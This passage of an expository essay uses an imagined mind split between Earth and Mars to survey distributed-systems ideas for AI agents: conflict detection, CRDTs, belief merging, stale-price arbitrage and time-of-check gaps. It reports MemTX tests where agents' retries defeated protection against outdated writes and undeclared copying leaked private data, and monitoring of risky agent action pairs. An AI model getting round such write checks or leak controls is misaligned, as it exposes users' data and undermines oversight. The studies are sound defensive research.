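Zhe Yu and colleagues also built CAVERT, which uses language models to extract the relevant evidence from a log and fixed rules to reach a verdict. Its verdict matched the human verdict in 87.1 per cent of 720 runs, compared with 80.6 per cent for a language model given the same duties as instructions. CAVERT can also block an action before it takes effect and show the agent what to look up again. In tests with deliberate faults on AppWorld, a simulated set of everyday apps, agents completed 122 of 180 tasks with CAVERT's guidance and 89 with simpler rules that could block the same actions. In a separate test on long tasks, agents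 with this protection used 24.6 per cent more tokens than unprotected agents.

### Which failures are new

Khan regards the failures he describes as versions of known ones. Databases have long prevented stale generation by checking recorded reads before a write, and causal cascades by cancelling transactions that depended on a cancelled one. Long generation makes stale reads more likely and means each retry takes more computation, but it doesn't create a new type of error. Three other features of agents fit the older models less well.

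Agents differ from databases most in having unrecorded dependencies. A database can list everything a transaction has read, but an agent may inherit a plan or summary from another agent without the information behind it, and nobody can directly observe which parts of the agent's context influenced a decision. Chen and colleagues recommend recording everything the planner received. This is safe, but it makes agents replan when an irrelevant input changes, and it can't cover premises that came from the model's training.

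The set of available tools can also change while an agent is generating. If we treat the list of tools as another stored item, a phantom tool is a stale read of that list, but a check can catch it only if the check includes the list. In Khan's scripted tests, snapshot isolation eliminated stale generation but left phantom tools at 21.1 per cent, the same rate as without protection, because it checked only the stored values, not the list of tools.

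Finally, agents take actions that nobody can undo, such as sending an email. Database recovery assumes the system can reverse an abandoned transaction. *Atomix* (2026) instead holds back irreversible actions until the transaction is ready to finish. In its tests, it stopped all 500 invalid messages and released all 500 valid ones. *Cordon* (2026) uses a similar delay and notes that ordinary recovery no longer applies once an action has been released.

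Even a final check leaves a gap before the action takes effect, which an attacker could exploit. In one of Chen and colleagues' live runs, an input changed during this gap and the action went ahead.

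## Reconciling beliefs after a separation

Suppose an antenna on Mars fails on 1 June, and Earth and Mars can't exchange messages until 1 July. Both sites keep using their own stores. On 3 June Earth promises the ship to Ada. On 20 June Mars, whose store still shows the ship promised to nobody, promises it to Ben. When the link returns, each site has a month of changes that the other lacks. The mind then has to find where its sites' records conflict, reconcile them and decide what to believe.

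### Detecting conflicts

If two copies of an item differ, one may be out of date, or both sites may have changed the item without knowing of each other's change. The mind can replace an outdated copy automatically, but independent changes require a decision. Timestamps don't distinguish the two cases. Mars wrote "Ben" after Earth wrote "Ada", but Mars could have done so because Ada had withdrawn or because it had never heard of her.

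*Version vectors*, which Parker and colleagues introduced in *Detection of Mutual Inconsistency in Distributed Systems* (1983), do distinguish them. A version vector works like a vector clock, but it belongs to one stored item and counts only the changes each site has made to that item. The vectors below give Earth's count first, then Mars's.

| Item | On 1 June | Earth's copy on 1 July | Mars's copy on 1 July | Conclusion |
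|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bridge | open [2, 1] | open [2, 1] | out [2, 2] | Earth's copy is outdated |
| Departure | Friday [1, 0] | Monday [3, 0] | Friday [1, 0] | Mars's copy is outdated |
| Holder of the ship | nobody [1, 1] | Ada [2, 1] | Ben [1, 2] | Concurrent changes |
| Dock | 4 [1, 0] | 7 [2, 0] | 7 [1, 1] | Concurrent changes with the same result |

A copy is outdated if its vector is smaller than the other copy's. If the vectors differ and neither is smaller, the changes were concurrent. Concurrent changes don't always conflict, since both sites may have moved the ship to dock 7 for the same reason.

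Once Earth has settled who gets the ship, it takes the larger number in each position of the two old vectors, which gives [2, 2], and adds one to its own position for the decision. The result, [3, 2], is larger than both old vectors, so every site can recognise it as the newer version. But if Mars settles the question separately at the same time, its decision gets [2, 3], and the two decisions conflict. The mind can avoid this by letting only one site decide or by giving all sites the same fixed rule.

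Version vectors miss conflicts between different items, such as the earlier one between the ship's fuel and its reserve. Each item changes at only one site, so neither vector indicates a problem.

A site can also make an outdated belief look new. Suppose Mars copies Earth's entry for Ada and then writes "Ben" again without reconsidering. The entry now has the vector [2, 3], as if Mars had deliberately overruled Earth. Something similar happened in tests of *MemTX*, a system that checks what agents write to shared memory. It correctly rejected an outdated write, but the agent tried again in a new transaction whose starting snapshot included the newer value, so the write no longer counted as outdated. With three of the five language models tested, such retries defeated the protection against outdated writes in all nine systems compared.

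### Last-writer-wins

The simplest way to settle a conflict is *last-writer-wins*. Every write carries a timestamp, and all sites keep the write with the latest timestamp, breaking ties by a fixed ranking of the sites. Earth and Mars then both record Ben as the holder.

This rule also erases the evidence of a conflict. If the mind has no separate log of its promises, no site remembers Ada, so the mind won't apologise to her or offer her another ship.

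Last-writer-wins can even discard compatible changes. Suppose the mind stores Ada's address and telephone number as a single item. If Earth updates the address and Mars later updates the number, the merged item has the new number but the old address. Storing the address and number separately would avoid this.

A later write may also rest on worse evidence. Mars might copy a figure from an old report a day after Earth has measured the real value. A wrongly set clock does longer-lasting damage. If Mars's clock is a year ahead, its writes will override everyone else's for a year.

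### Bayou's merge procedures

*Managing Update Conflicts in Bayou* (1995), by Terry, Theimer and colleagues, describes a storage system for computers that are often disconnected. A write in Bayou has three parts: the change itself, a check that the change is still appropriate, and a *merge procedure* that determines what to do if it isn't. For example, a reservation for a meeting room can include alternative times in case somebody else has already taken the room.

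One copy of the data, the primary, decides the final order of the writes. Until then, a write is tentative. Suppose Earth holds the primary, and each promise includes the check "nobody has the ship" and the merge procedure "put the customer on the waiting list". The promises then merge as follows:

1. On 3 June Earth records the promise to Ada as final.
2. On 20 June Mars finds no holder and tentatively records Ben.
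3. On 1 July Mars receives Ada's promise. It undoes its own write, applies Earth's and runs Ben's write again.
4. The check now fails, so the merge procedure puts Ben on the waiting list. Earth runs the same write, gets the same result and makes it final.

Unlike last-writer-wins, this gives Ben's request a sensible outcome. But someone must foresee each kind of conflict and write a procedure for it that produces the same result at every site. Bayou also lets applications distinguish tentative from final data, so Mars could have told Ben on 20 June that the promise was provisional.

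The name "eventual consistency" also comes from Terry and colleagues' work on Bayou. According to Pat Helland in *Don't Get Stuck in the CON Game (V3)*, Terry later said he should have called it "eventual convergence".

### Conflict-free replicated data types

For some kinds of data, the sites can merge their copies without a primary, a final order or special procedures. Marc Shapiro, Nuno Preguiça and colleagues defined these *conflict-free replicated data types* (CRDTs) in 2011. If A ⊔ B stands for the result of merging copies A and B, the merge must meet three conditions:

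| Condition | Formula | What no longer matters | Rule that fails only this condition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Associative | (A ⊔ B) ⊔ C = A ⊔ (B ⊔ C) | Which copies the sites merge first | Take the average of two numbers |
| Commutative | A ⊔ B = B ⊔ A | Which copy arrives first | Keep whatever arrived last |
| Idempotent | A ⊔ A = A | How often the same copy arrives | Add the two numbers |

Averaging 2 and 4 and then averaging the result with 8 gives 5.5, but averaging 4 and 8 first and then averaging the result with 2 gives 4. In the original story of the ship, Earth and Mars swapped beliefs because each kept whatever arrived last.

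A set merged by union meets all three conditions. Suppose each site keeps a set of people who are interested in the ship:

- Earth has {Ada, Cem}.
- The Moon has {Ada, Dina}.
- Mars has {Ben}.

If Earth and the Moon merge first, they get {Ada, Cem, Dina}, and adding Mars's set gives {Ada, Ben, Cem, Dina}. If Earth and Mars merge first, they get {Ada, Ben, Cem}, and adding the Moon's set gives the same four people. If Mars's set arrives a second time, nothing changes.

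Local changes must also add information without removing any, so that merging an old copy with a newer version gives the newer version. Deleting a name from a plain set breaks this rule, and the name returns when the set is merged with a copy that still has it. This is a particular problem for goals the mind has given up.

Together these conditions guarantee convergence, because each site's copy is the merge of all the changes it has received, and the order, grouping and repetition of those changes make no difference.

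The conditions sometimes require storing more than the value of interest. Suppose Earth sells 3 tonnes of fuel during the separation and Mars sells 2. If the sites add their totals whenever they exchange messages, a repeated message makes the result too large. Instead, each site can store a list with separate totals for Earth and Mars, and keep the larger number in each position when it merges two lists. Merging [3, 0] with [0, 2] gives [3, 2], which adds up to 5 tonnes however often the sites repeat the exchange.

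Sites can send each other individual operations instead of whole copies. These operations must give the same result in any order, unless the system delivers them in a suitable order. Helland points out that Shapiro and his colleagues proved the two methods equivalent.

### The same result everywhere, but not a sensible one

All of the following rules for the holder of the ship are associative, commutative and idempotent:

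- Keep both names. Both sites then record {Ada, Ben}, although only one person can have the ship.
- Keep the name with the latest timestamp. Both sites record Ben.
- Keep the name that comes first in the alphabet. Both sites record Ada.

Choosing the higher-ranked of two values always meets the conditions, however arbitrary the ranking, so the conditions guarantee that the sites agree but not that there is a good reason for the choice.

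Pugachev (2025), in *CodeCRDT*, observed this difference in language-model agents that wrote programs in a shared document. He compared agents working in parallel with agents working one after another, in 600 runs. The copies converged in every run, but when he inspected 60 runs, he found conflicts in meaning, such as duplicate declarations by two agents. He estimates that 5 to 10 per cent of runs contained such conflicts, but the same passage gives rates of 20 per cent for simple tasks and 80 per cent for complex ones. An overall rate can't be lower than both, so the true rate is unclear.

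CodeCRDT also uses last-writer-wins to divide work among agents. An agent claims a task by writing its name next to it, waiting 50 milliseconds and checking whether its name is still there. This prevents two agents from taking the same task only if competing claims arrive before the check. Pugachev reports that half of all updates took 50 milliseconds or more, and 5 per cent took at least 200, so two agents could still take the same task. If Earth and Mars claimed the ship this way, they would have to wait at least 20 minutes before checking.

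Another option is to merge everything by union and decide what to believe only when reading. *StateFuse* (Volkov, Li and Luo, 2026) does this for shared agent memory. It stores claims and retractions as permanent entries and reports a conflict if an item that should have one value has several. A program called a resolver may then choose a value or leave the conflict unresolved, but it can't change the entries.

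Volkov and colleagues compared several memory systems on 282 questions about conflicting facts. StateFuse and last-writer-wins both answered 97.5 per cent correctly, largely because the correct answer was often the most recent fact. StateFuse reported every conflict, while last-writer-wins reported none. A more cautious resolver, which declined to settle close conflicts, cut StateFuse's accuracy to 64.9 per cent but reduced its rate of confident wrong answers only from 2.5 to 2.1 per cent.

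Caution was more useful in a set of 50 artificial tasks where agents could verify facts before acting. Agents with the cautious resolver succeeded in all of them, while agents using last-writer-wins succeeded in 60 per cent. Keeping a disagreement on record is therefore most valuable when the mind still has time to investigate it. A plain list of the competing values worked as well as StateFuse in both tests.

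StateFuse also lets an agent retract a claim by its content, without knowing the identifier another site gave it. Mars may need this after a separation to correct a claim that Earth recorded in June under an identifier Mars has never seen. Retracting by content worked in all 13 test cases, compared with 10 for retracting by identifier.

### Merging beliefs under a constraint

Records can be merged one item at a time, but beliefs also have to fit together. Sébastien Konieczny and Ramón Pino Pérez set out nine postulates for this in *Merging Information Under Constraints* (2002). The constraint is something the result must respect, such as a law of physics. Five of the postulates can be put roughly as follows:

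- The result obeys the constraint.
- If the constraint can be satisfied at all, the result contains no contradiction.
- If the sites' beliefs are compatible with one another and with the constraint, the result keeps all of them.
- Rewording a belief makes no difference.
- When only two sites merge beliefs that obey the constraint, the result doesn't favour either of them.

The other four require that merging behaves coherently when groups of sites combine or the constraint becomes stricter.

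Several merge rules satisfy all nine postulates but give different results. Suppose the mind owns an abandoned station on Ceres. Earth and the Moon believe that its power supply, water pump and oxygen generator all work, while Mars believes that none of them does. Under the constraint that the generator needs water and the pump needs power, only four states are possible. The distance from a site's belief to a state is the number of devices on which the two differ.

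| Possible state | Distance from Earth | Distance from the Moon | Distance from Mars | Sum | Distances sorted from largest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All three work | 0 | 0 | 3 | 3 | 3, 0, 0 |
| Power and water work | 1 | 1 | 2 | 4 | 2, 1, 1 |
| Only the power works | 2 | 2 | 1 | 5 | 2, 2, 1 |
| Nothing works | 3 | 3 | 0 | 6 | 3, 3, 0 |

The *sum* operator selects the state with the smallest total distance, so the mind concludes that everything works. The *Gmax* operator compares the largest distances first and uses the next largest to break ties. It selects "power and water work" because no site is more than 2 away from that state and the next-largest distance is 1 rather than 2.

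Sum follows the majority, while Gmax picks a compromise that isn't too far from any site's position. A compromise makes sense when the sites have different goals. It can be odd for questions of fact. Here the compromise is that only the oxygen generator had failed, which none of the sites believed.

But the majority may be illusory, because the Moon remained in contact with Earth during June and may have copied Earth's belief. If we leave the Moon out, all four states have a sum of 3, and the sum operator yields no conclusion.

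The order of merging matters too. If Earth and the Moon merge first under the sum operator, they agree that everything works. Merging this result with Mars's belief leaves all four states open. But if Earth and Mars merge first, they leave all four states open, and merging that result with the Moon's belief leads to the conclusion that everything works. The operator is not associative, so pairwise merging can leave the sites with different conclusions. They can avoid this by exchanging their original beliefs, storing them as a set merged by union, and applying the operator to the whole set at once.

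### Counting shared evidence only once

A similar problem affects probabilities. Suppose the mind wants to know whether there is ice under a crater and starts with even odds. Before the separation, both sites receive a radar image that is four times as likely if there is ice as if there isn't, which raises the odds to 4 to 1. During June, Earth finds an old survey whose results are three times as likely if there is ice, and Mars analyses a soil sample whose results are twice as likely if there is ice.

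| | Evidence used | Odds of ice |
|---|---|---|
| Earth | Radar and survey: 4 × 3 | 12 to 1 |
| Mars | Radar and soil: 4 × 2 | 8 to 1 |
| Multiplying the sites' odds | Radar twice: 12 × 8 | 96 to 1 |
| Dividing out the shared evidence | Everything once: 12 × 8 / 4 | 24 to 1 |

The correct odds of ice are 24 to 1, provided that the survey and the soil sample are independent once we know whether there is ice. That leaves a 4 per cent chance of no ice. Multiplying the sites' odds lowers this to about 1 per cent because it counts the radar image twice.

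Repeating the exchange makes the error worse. If both sites adopt odds of 96 to 1 and then exchange and multiply them again, they reach 9,216 to 1 without any new evidence. This happens because multiplication, although associative and commutative, isn't idempotent.

If the sites merge their sets of evidence instead, they count shared evidence only once. If Earth stores {radar, survey} and Mars stores {radar, soil}, their union is {radar, survey, soil}, from which each site can calculate 4 × 3 × 2 = 24. The sites must therefore record each belief's *provenance*, the evidence it came from. They also need a common identifier for each piece of evidence, or "the radar image" and "the picture from the May flyover" might count as two observations.

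Provenance also lets a mind weigh claims by the quality of their evidence. In *LatticeMind*, Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026) built an agent memory that gives priority to the better-supported claim but can keep the weaker one on record as contested. They tested it on 75 questions for which three sources disagreed, and replaced the sources' names with neutral labels so a name like "authoritative source" couldn't give away the answer. LatticeMind answered 97 per cent correctly, compared with 63 per cent for a single agent that read everything and 61 per cent for the best of the methods that combined several agents' answers, including majority voting and debate. All these results come from one language model. On planning tasks, LatticeMind did better than simply joining the agents' outputs in three of four tests, but it didn't replace methods that let agents deliberate.

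### When the provenance is lost

Agents often lose track of where a belief came from. *MemTX* can stop an agent from publishing private information in a shared summary, but only if the agent declares which record it used. In one group of tests, agents copied the information without declaring its source, and all nine systems failed every case with all five language models.

This weakness is easy to miss in the overall scores. MemTX passed 75.6 to 95.6 per cent of 90 tests written by its developers, depending on the language model. It came first with four of the models, but with GPT-5.5, the strongest, it was statistically tied with a competitor that scored 77.8 per cent.

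If two sites no longer know how much evidence they share, they can't divide it out. *Covariance intersection*, which Simon Julier and Jeffrey Uhlmann published in 1997, merges numerical estimates safely in this situation. Each estimate comes with a covariance matrix, which describes how uncertain it is in each direction and how the errors are related. With a and b as the estimates and A and B as their matrices, the merged estimate c and its matrix C are:

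C⁻¹ = ωA⁻¹ + (1 − ω)B⁻¹

c = C(ωA⁻¹a + (1 − ω)B⁻¹b)

The weight ω lies between 0 and 1, and the sites usually choose it to minimize the remaining uncertainty. As long as neither site overstates its precision, the merged estimate won't either, however much evidence the sites share.

Suppose both sites track an asteroid. Earth's estimate has a variance of 1 from left to right and 4 from top to bottom, and Mars's has 4 and 1. If their errors were independent, merging would reduce both variances to 0.8. Covariance intersection with equal weights gives 1.6, which is less precise but safe even if the errors are correlated. If the sites measured only one quantity, covariance intersection would keep the more precise estimate.

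The corresponding rule for the ice is a weighted geometric average of the odds. With equal weights, it gives about 9.8 to 1, the square root of 12 × 8. The average doesn't count the radar image twice, but it loses much of the new evidence from June. The mind can reach 24 to 1 only if it knows what the sites had in common.

### Majority voting on linked beliefs

The sites might instead vote on each belief. This works for a single yes-or-no question if the number of sites is odd, but it can fail when beliefs depend on one another. Suppose the ship can leave if and only if it is fit to fly and the crew is ready.

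| Site | The ship is fit | The crew is ready | The ship can leave |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earth | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Moon | Yes | No | No |
| Mars | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

Each site is consistent, but the majority accepts both conditions and rejects what follows from them. Christian List and Philip Pettit showed in *Aggregating Sets of Judgments* (2002) that other voting rules have the same problem. For two or more sites and linked propositions like these, no rule can meet all of the following conditions:

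- It accepts any combination of judgments, as long as each site is complete and consistent.
- It gives all sites equal weight.
- It decides each proposition only by the sites' judgments on that proposition, and in the same way for every proposition.
- Its result is always complete and consistent.

The mind must therefore give up at least one of them. The main escapes lead to different decisions about the ship:

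| Escape | Result |
|---|---|
| Vote on the two conditions and derive the conclusion | The ship can leave, although two sites deny it |
| Vote only on the conclusion | The ship can't leave, but the mind has no agreed reason |
| Accept a judgment only if more than two thirds of the sites share it | The mind has no view on any of the three |
| Let Mars judge the ship and Earth judge the crew | The ship can't leave because it isn't fit |

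The two-thirds rule can't produce the contradiction. If the mind accepted "fit", "ready" and "can't leave", each would be rejected by fewer than a third of the sites, so at least one site would accept all three, which no consistent site does.

Letting the site with the best evidence decide each question violates equal weight, but a mind has less reason than a committee to treat its members equally. If the ship is docked on Mars and the crew is training on Earth, the Mars site should have the best evidence about the ship, and the Earth site about the crew.

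The sum operator also avoids this problem, but its result depends on what we count. If we measure distances only by the two conditions, it selects "fit and ready", so the ship can leave. If we also count disagreement about the conclusion, the three sites' positions tie with a sum of 4 each.

The sites can often avoid voting by exchanging evidence. If the Moon site thinks the crew isn't ready because the site hasn't seen the latest medical reports, Earth can send those reports.

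### Conflicts that summaries leave out

Sites that exchange only summaries of their evidence may never discover that it conflicts. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Multi-Agent Memory Inconsistency* with language-model agents that reviewed collections of legal documents. The researchers planted 73 contradictions, in which documents gave different numbers for the same fact. In one arrangement, a single agent read the documents and wrote the report. In another, a lead agent wrote the report but had to leave the reading to worker agents, each of which received part of the collection.

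Across three language models, the workers collectively found both numbers in 68.7 per cent of cases, compared with 50.2 per cent for the single agent. But the lead's reports identified only 13.2 per cent of the contradictions, while the single agent's reports identified 16.2 per cent. Most of the information was lost when the workers reported to the lead, because nothing indicates that a number matters to a worker that sees only one of the two. The workers passed on both numbers in only 35.2 per cent of the cases in which they had found both.

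| Who read the two numbers | Contradictions identified by the team | Identified by the single agent in the same cases |
|---|---|---|
| One worker read both | 34.2% | 22.5% |
| Different workers read them | 10.0% | 18.9% |

These groups depend on what the workers happened to read, so some of the difference may reflect harder cases. Even when both numbers reached the lead from different agents, it identified only 17.1 per cent of the contradictions, though there were just 35 such cases.

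A third arrangement let the lead read documents itself and decide whether to use workers. This arrangement identified 24.2 per cent of the contradictions, the highest share. The equivalent for Earth and Mars would be to exchange their full logs on 1 July and let at least one site read both.

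## Profiting from an agent's outdated beliefs

Until an agent's parts on Earth and Mars have reconciled their beliefs, an outsider may be able to profit from the difference. Traders profit from each other in the same way when prices in distant financial markets take time to adjust, and economists have measured the cost.

### Stale prices in financial markets

A *quote* is a standing offer to buy or sell at a stated price. Futures on the S&P 500, an index of large American companies, trade in Chicago, and a fund that follows the same index trades in New York. When the futures rise, the fund is worth more too, but the quotes in New York show the old price until their owners change them. A trader who sees the rise before they do can buy the fund at the old price and sell the futures at the new one. Economists call this *latency arbitrage*, and traders use the word *sniping* for taking an outdated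 quote.

Budish, Cramton and Shim (2015), in *The High-Frequency Trading Arms Race*, measured how long such gaps between the two prices lasted. According to a summary by the Federal Reserve Bank of Richmond, the median fell from 97 milliseconds in 2005 to 7 in 2011, but the opportunities stayed equally profitable. The profit depends on how far the price moves, so faster trading changes who makes the profit and how soon, but not its size.

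Even tiny advantages are therefore valuable. In *The Case for Frequent Batch Auctions*, Budish (2023) mentions a company that spent 300 million dollars on a cable between New York and Chicago to cut the round-trip time from 16 to 13 milliseconds. Competitors soon made the cable obsolete.

Being as fast as everyone else doesn't protect the owner of a quote, because exchanges process messages one at a time. Suppose ten equally fast firms see the same news at the same moment. One tries to withdraw its outdated quote, and the other nine try to trade against it. The owner's message comes first only one time in ten. Firms that offer quotes therefore charge every customer a wider margin to cover these losses. In Budish's model, investors ultimately pay for everything the firms spend on speed.

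### Counting the races

Ordinary market records show who took a quote but not who tried too late to take or withdraw it. Aquilina, Budish and O'Neill (2021), in *Quantifying the high-frequency trading "arms race"*, obtained all the messages between traders and the London Stock Exchange for 43 trading days in 2015, about 2.2 billion in total. They looked for moments when several traders tried to take the same quote, or when some tried to take it while its owner tried to withdraw it, and at least one of these attempts failed.

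| Measure | Result |
|---|---|
| Races per day in the average FTSE 100 share (one of Britain's 100 largest companies) | 537, about one a minute |
| Most common lead of the winner over the first loser | 5 to 10 microseconds |
| Share of FTSE 100 trading volume that takes place in races | 22% |
| Average value of a race | About £2 |
| Share of races won by the top six firms | 82% |
| Total at stake per year in Britain | About £60 million |
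| Total at stake per year in share markets worldwide | About $5 billion |

In about 4 per cent of races, the winner's message arrived slightly later than a rival's, but the exchange processed it first because the exchange's machines vary a little in speed. In about a fifth of races, the winner showed a loss one second later.

Aquilina and colleagues estimate that sniping adds 0.53 basis points (hundredths of a per cent) to the cost of trades outside races. Investors paid a little over 3 basis points in total, so eliminating sniping would reduce that cost by about 17 per cent. The worldwide figure is less certain because it is extrapolated from nine weeks of British data. Estimates range from 2.3 to 8.4 billion dollars, depending on how a race is defined. For 2020, when trading was unusually heavy, the estimate rises to 7 billion dollars.

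People disagree about whether this is a lot of money. The writer Michael Lewis has called the market "rigged", while a lobbyist for high-speed traders called widespread latency arbitrage "a myth". Aquilina and colleagues see some truth in both views. Half a basis point matters little to ordinary savers, but it matters to large investors, and a few firms earn a great deal from it.

Economic theory doesn't settle whether fast trading is harmful overall. *Low Latency Trading on Macroeconomic Announcements* (2021) contrasts the argument of Budish and his co-authors with one by Jovanovic and Menkveld, who point out that fast traders can also update their own quotes before anyone snipes them, which lets them offer better terms. The London study doesn't refute this, because it measures only the harm from fast trading.

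Not every price gap costs somebody money. Several earlier studies compared the prices of the same share on different American exchanges. Aquilina and colleagues regard the resulting profit estimates as upper bounds, because the data don't show which gaps a trader could actually have exploited. Similarly, a record of what each site of a mind believed would show where the sites disagreed, but not whether an outsider could have profited.

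### One agent with two prices

Suppose the mind offers a bet that pays 1 unit if there is ice under a crater and nothing otherwise. Earth thinks the probability of ice is 0.7 and Mars thinks it is 0.4. Each site will buy or sell the bet at a price equal to its own probability. An outsider, Eva, buys one bet from Mars and sells one to Earth.

| Eva's gains and losses | If there is ice | If there is no ice |
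|---|---|---|
| She buys a bet from Mars | −0.4 | −0.4 |
| She sells a bet to Earth | +0.7 | +0.7 |
| Mars settles its bet | +1 | 0 |
| She settles her bet with Earth | −1 | 0 |
| Total | +0.3 | +0.3 |

Both sites pay from the same funds, so the mind loses 0.3 whatever is under the crater. Philosophers call a set of bets that guarantees a loss a *Dutch book*, and they often argue that anyone who accepts such bets has irrational degrees of belief.

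That argument usually concerns one person at one time. For example, someone who gives different probabilities to two logically equivalent statements will accept bets that together are certain to lose money. *Should we agree?* (2022) points out that the same structure arises when two people give different probabilities to the same statement.

It also describes an argument about accuracy instead of money: if members of a group disagree, there is always a single probability they could all adopt that would make the group as a whole more accurate, whatever the truth is. Measured by squared error, the sites' inaccuracies at 0.7 and 0.4 add up to 0.45 if there is ice and 0.65 if there isn't. If both sites adopted 0.55, the totals would be 0.405 and 0.605.

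But the sites can't adopt a common figure before they hear from each other, and the evidence may not support 0.55. When the two sites pooled their evidence in the earlier ice example, the correct probability was higher than either site's own.

David Christensen argued in *Clever Bookies and Coherent Beliefs* (1991) that a guaranteed loss doesn't always show irrationality. A married couple with a joint account can lose money the same way if they disagree, even if each has good reasons for their opinion.

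Whether the mind is at fault depends on why its sites disagree. If Earth has a survey that hasn't reached Mars yet, both probabilities may be right for the evidence each site has. If the sites have exchanged all their evidence and still assign 0.7 and 0.4, distance no longer explains the difference, and the mind is fragmented. Even in the first case, we could criticise the mind's policy of letting both sites bet on the same question without a margin when it knew they might have different information.

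### Why a site shouldn't always bet at its own probability

Rabinowicz and Bovens (2009), in *A Dutch book for group decision-making?*, discuss a group whose members share a goal and reason well, yet seem bound to lose. In the standard version of the puzzle, three players each wear a hat that is white or black at random. They can't see any hats at first. The bet in question pays 4 dollars if the hats are not all the same colour, which has a probability of three quarters. The game goes as follows:

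1. The group buys the bet from a bookmaker for 3 dollars, a fair price.
2. The lights go on, and each player sees the other two hats. At least one player always sees two hats of the same colour, and now gives the bet a probability of one half.
3. The bookmaker offers to buy one such bet back for 2 dollars. This also seems fair to that player.

If the player sells, the group is certain to lose 1 dollar. But Rabinowicz and Bovens show that a rational player would refuse, even one who cares only about the group's winnings, because offering to sell changes the outcome only when it loses money. If all the hats match, every player sees two matching hats, so somebody else would sell anyway. If they don't match, only one player would sell, and the sale would lose money.

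*Bets on Hats* (2012) concludes that the Dutch book against the group is flawed because it assumes that people bet at odds that match their degrees of belief. A site of a distributed mind could likewise refuse to sell a bet at 0.4 while keeping its probability at 0.4, because it knows the other site may be buying the same bet at a higher price.

### What the outsider has to know

Eva could profit without a signal that outruns the mind's own messages by sending a partner to each planet with fixed instructions. The partner on Mars buys one bet if the price is 0.45 or less, and the partner on Earth sells one if the price is 0.65 or more. As long as the price is 0.4 on Mars and 0.7 on Earth, both trades go through and Eva gains 0.3. The partners don't need to contact each other or know anything about ice.

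But this plan guarantees a profit only if both trades happen. Suppose both sites start at 0.4, and at noon Earth receives a survey that is equally likely to raise its probability to 0.7 or lower it to 0.1. Both partners look at the prices just after noon.

- If the news is good, both trade, and Eva gains 0.3 for certain.
- If the news is bad, only the partner on Mars trades. Eva has paid 0.4 for a bet worth 0.1, an expected loss of 0.3.

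The two cases cancel out, so Eva gains nothing on average. The same holds for any fixed instructions if the sites started with the same beliefs and each price correctly reflects the evidence at that site. To profit on average, Eva needs either a disagreement she can predict, perhaps because the sites have long weighed the same evidence differently, or news that the site she deals with hasn't yet taken into account.

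She can get such news without a faster-than-light signal. Suppose the sites must always quote the same price and only the Earth site may change it. At 12:00 a drill on Mars brings up ice. The news reaches Earth at 12:10, and the site there orders a new price, which takes effect on both planets at 12:20. Anyone on Mars who saw the ice has 20 minutes to buy bets at the old price.

The sites never disagree in this case, so nobody can make a Dutch book by trading one against the other. But the mind can still lose money, because neither price reflects what the Mars site already knows. Making the sites agree can therefore prevent a Dutch book while exposing the mind to traders with newer information.

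### A simple estimate of the loss

We can estimate the average loss from five quantities:

- λ is the number of relevant news items per day.
- h is the head start, in minutes, that informed outsiders have over the site's own price.
- r is the number of bets they can make per minute.
- J is how far a news item moves the correct price.
- m is the margin, the amount a site adds to its probability when it sells a bet and subtracts when it buys one.

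Outsiders gain J − m on each bet, and don't bet if this is zero or less. If J is greater than m,

expected loss per day = λrh(J − m).

This assumes that every news item moves the price by the same amount and that head starts don't overlap. Suppose there are two news items a day, the head start is 20 minutes, and outsiders can place a bet every two minutes. If each item moves the price by 0.3 and the margin is 0.05, the mind loses 2 × 0.5 × 20 × 0.25 = 5 units a day.

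On a stock exchange, a sniper can take a quote only once. If somebody always takes it, the number of bets per news item, rh, is 1 however short the delay is, so the delay disappears from the formula. That is why the prize didn't shrink between 2005 and 2011. Budish's model also allows price moves of different sizes, multiplying the rate of jumps by the chance that a jump exceeds the margin and by the average excess.

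Uninformed customers can make up for the loss if they accept the margin. If c of them trade each day, the mind breaks even when

cm = λrh(J − m).

With 40 such customers a day and the other figures unchanged, the margin has to be 0.1, which makes both sides of the equation 4 units. If the mind could reduce the head start to 2 minutes, a margin of about 0.014 would be enough.

### What the defences cost

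Each defence below makes the mind less useful to honest customers in some way.

| Defence | How it limits the loss | What the mind gives up |
|---|---|---|
| Wider margins | With a margin of 0.15 at each site, Mars sells at 0.55 and Earth buys at 0.55, so Eva gains nothing | Customers who would trade only at a better price |
| Exposure limits per site | If each site may make only one bet on the ice, the two sites can't lose more than 0.3 to Eva's scheme | Larger deals, even when a site has good information |
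| Expiring offers | An old price lapses at a set time, even if the message that should replace it gets lost | Trades during an outage, when nobody can renew the offer |
| Batch auctions | The sites collect bids and offers, exchange them and settle them all at one price | Immediate trades |
| Confirmation before commitment | Mars asks Earth before accepting a bet | At least 20 minutes per trade, and all trades during an outage |

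Margins and exposure limits still work when the link is down, because each site can apply them on its own. The other three defences depend at some point on messages from the other site.

Budish and colleagues favour batch auctions, held for example every tenth of a second. All orders from the same interval then count as simultaneous. Traders who notice the same outdated price have to outbid one another, so they compete on price instead of speed. In a letter to the US regulator for futures markets, Budish and colleagues argue that continuous markets rest on an implicit assumption that computers and communications are infinitely fast.

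A mind on two planets could hold an auction at noon. Each site would send the other its list of bids and offers, and at 12:10 both could calculate the same price from the combined list. Eva's order to buy on Mars and her order to sell on Earth would go through at that one price, so she couldn't profit by trading between the planets.

There is less evidence on how well this works in practice. *A Theory of Stock Exchange Competition and Innovation* (2020) reported that all 13 American stock exchanges still traded continuously. The 17 per cent saving is therefore an estimate, based on the London data, of what a reform would achieve.

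The table doesn't show that a confirmation can be out of date by the time Mars acts on it. Earth might approve a bet at 12:10, receive bad news at 12:15 and be unable to stop Mars from accepting the bet at 12:20. To prevent this, Earth would have to check and commit in a single step at 12:10, and Mars would only pass on the result.

### Gaps between checking and acting in AI agents

Computer security researchers call this weakness a *time-of-check to time-of-use* vulnerability. A program checks a condition and then acts on the result, but an attacker changes the condition in between. Language-model agents have already followed outdated plans even without an attacker.

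Lilienthal and Hong (2025), in *Mind the Gap*, examined the same kind of gap as a security risk. They took 66 tasks from an existing test in which agents handle banking, travel, messages and office work. In 56 of them, one step read information and a later step relied on it staying the same. They labelled these tasks by hand, so the count covers tasks where an attack might be possible and doesn't measure how often one would succeed.

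They then tried three defences:

| Defence | Result |
|---|---|
| Rewriting the user's request to discourage risky plans | Vulnerable plans fell from 55 to 53 |
| Monitoring the agent's steps for risky pairs of actions | Found 25% of the vulnerable cases in the test's model solutions, and 14% in the agent's own plans |
| Combining the check and the action in one tool | The average gap between the two steps fell from 1.70 to 0.07 seconds in the messaging tasks |

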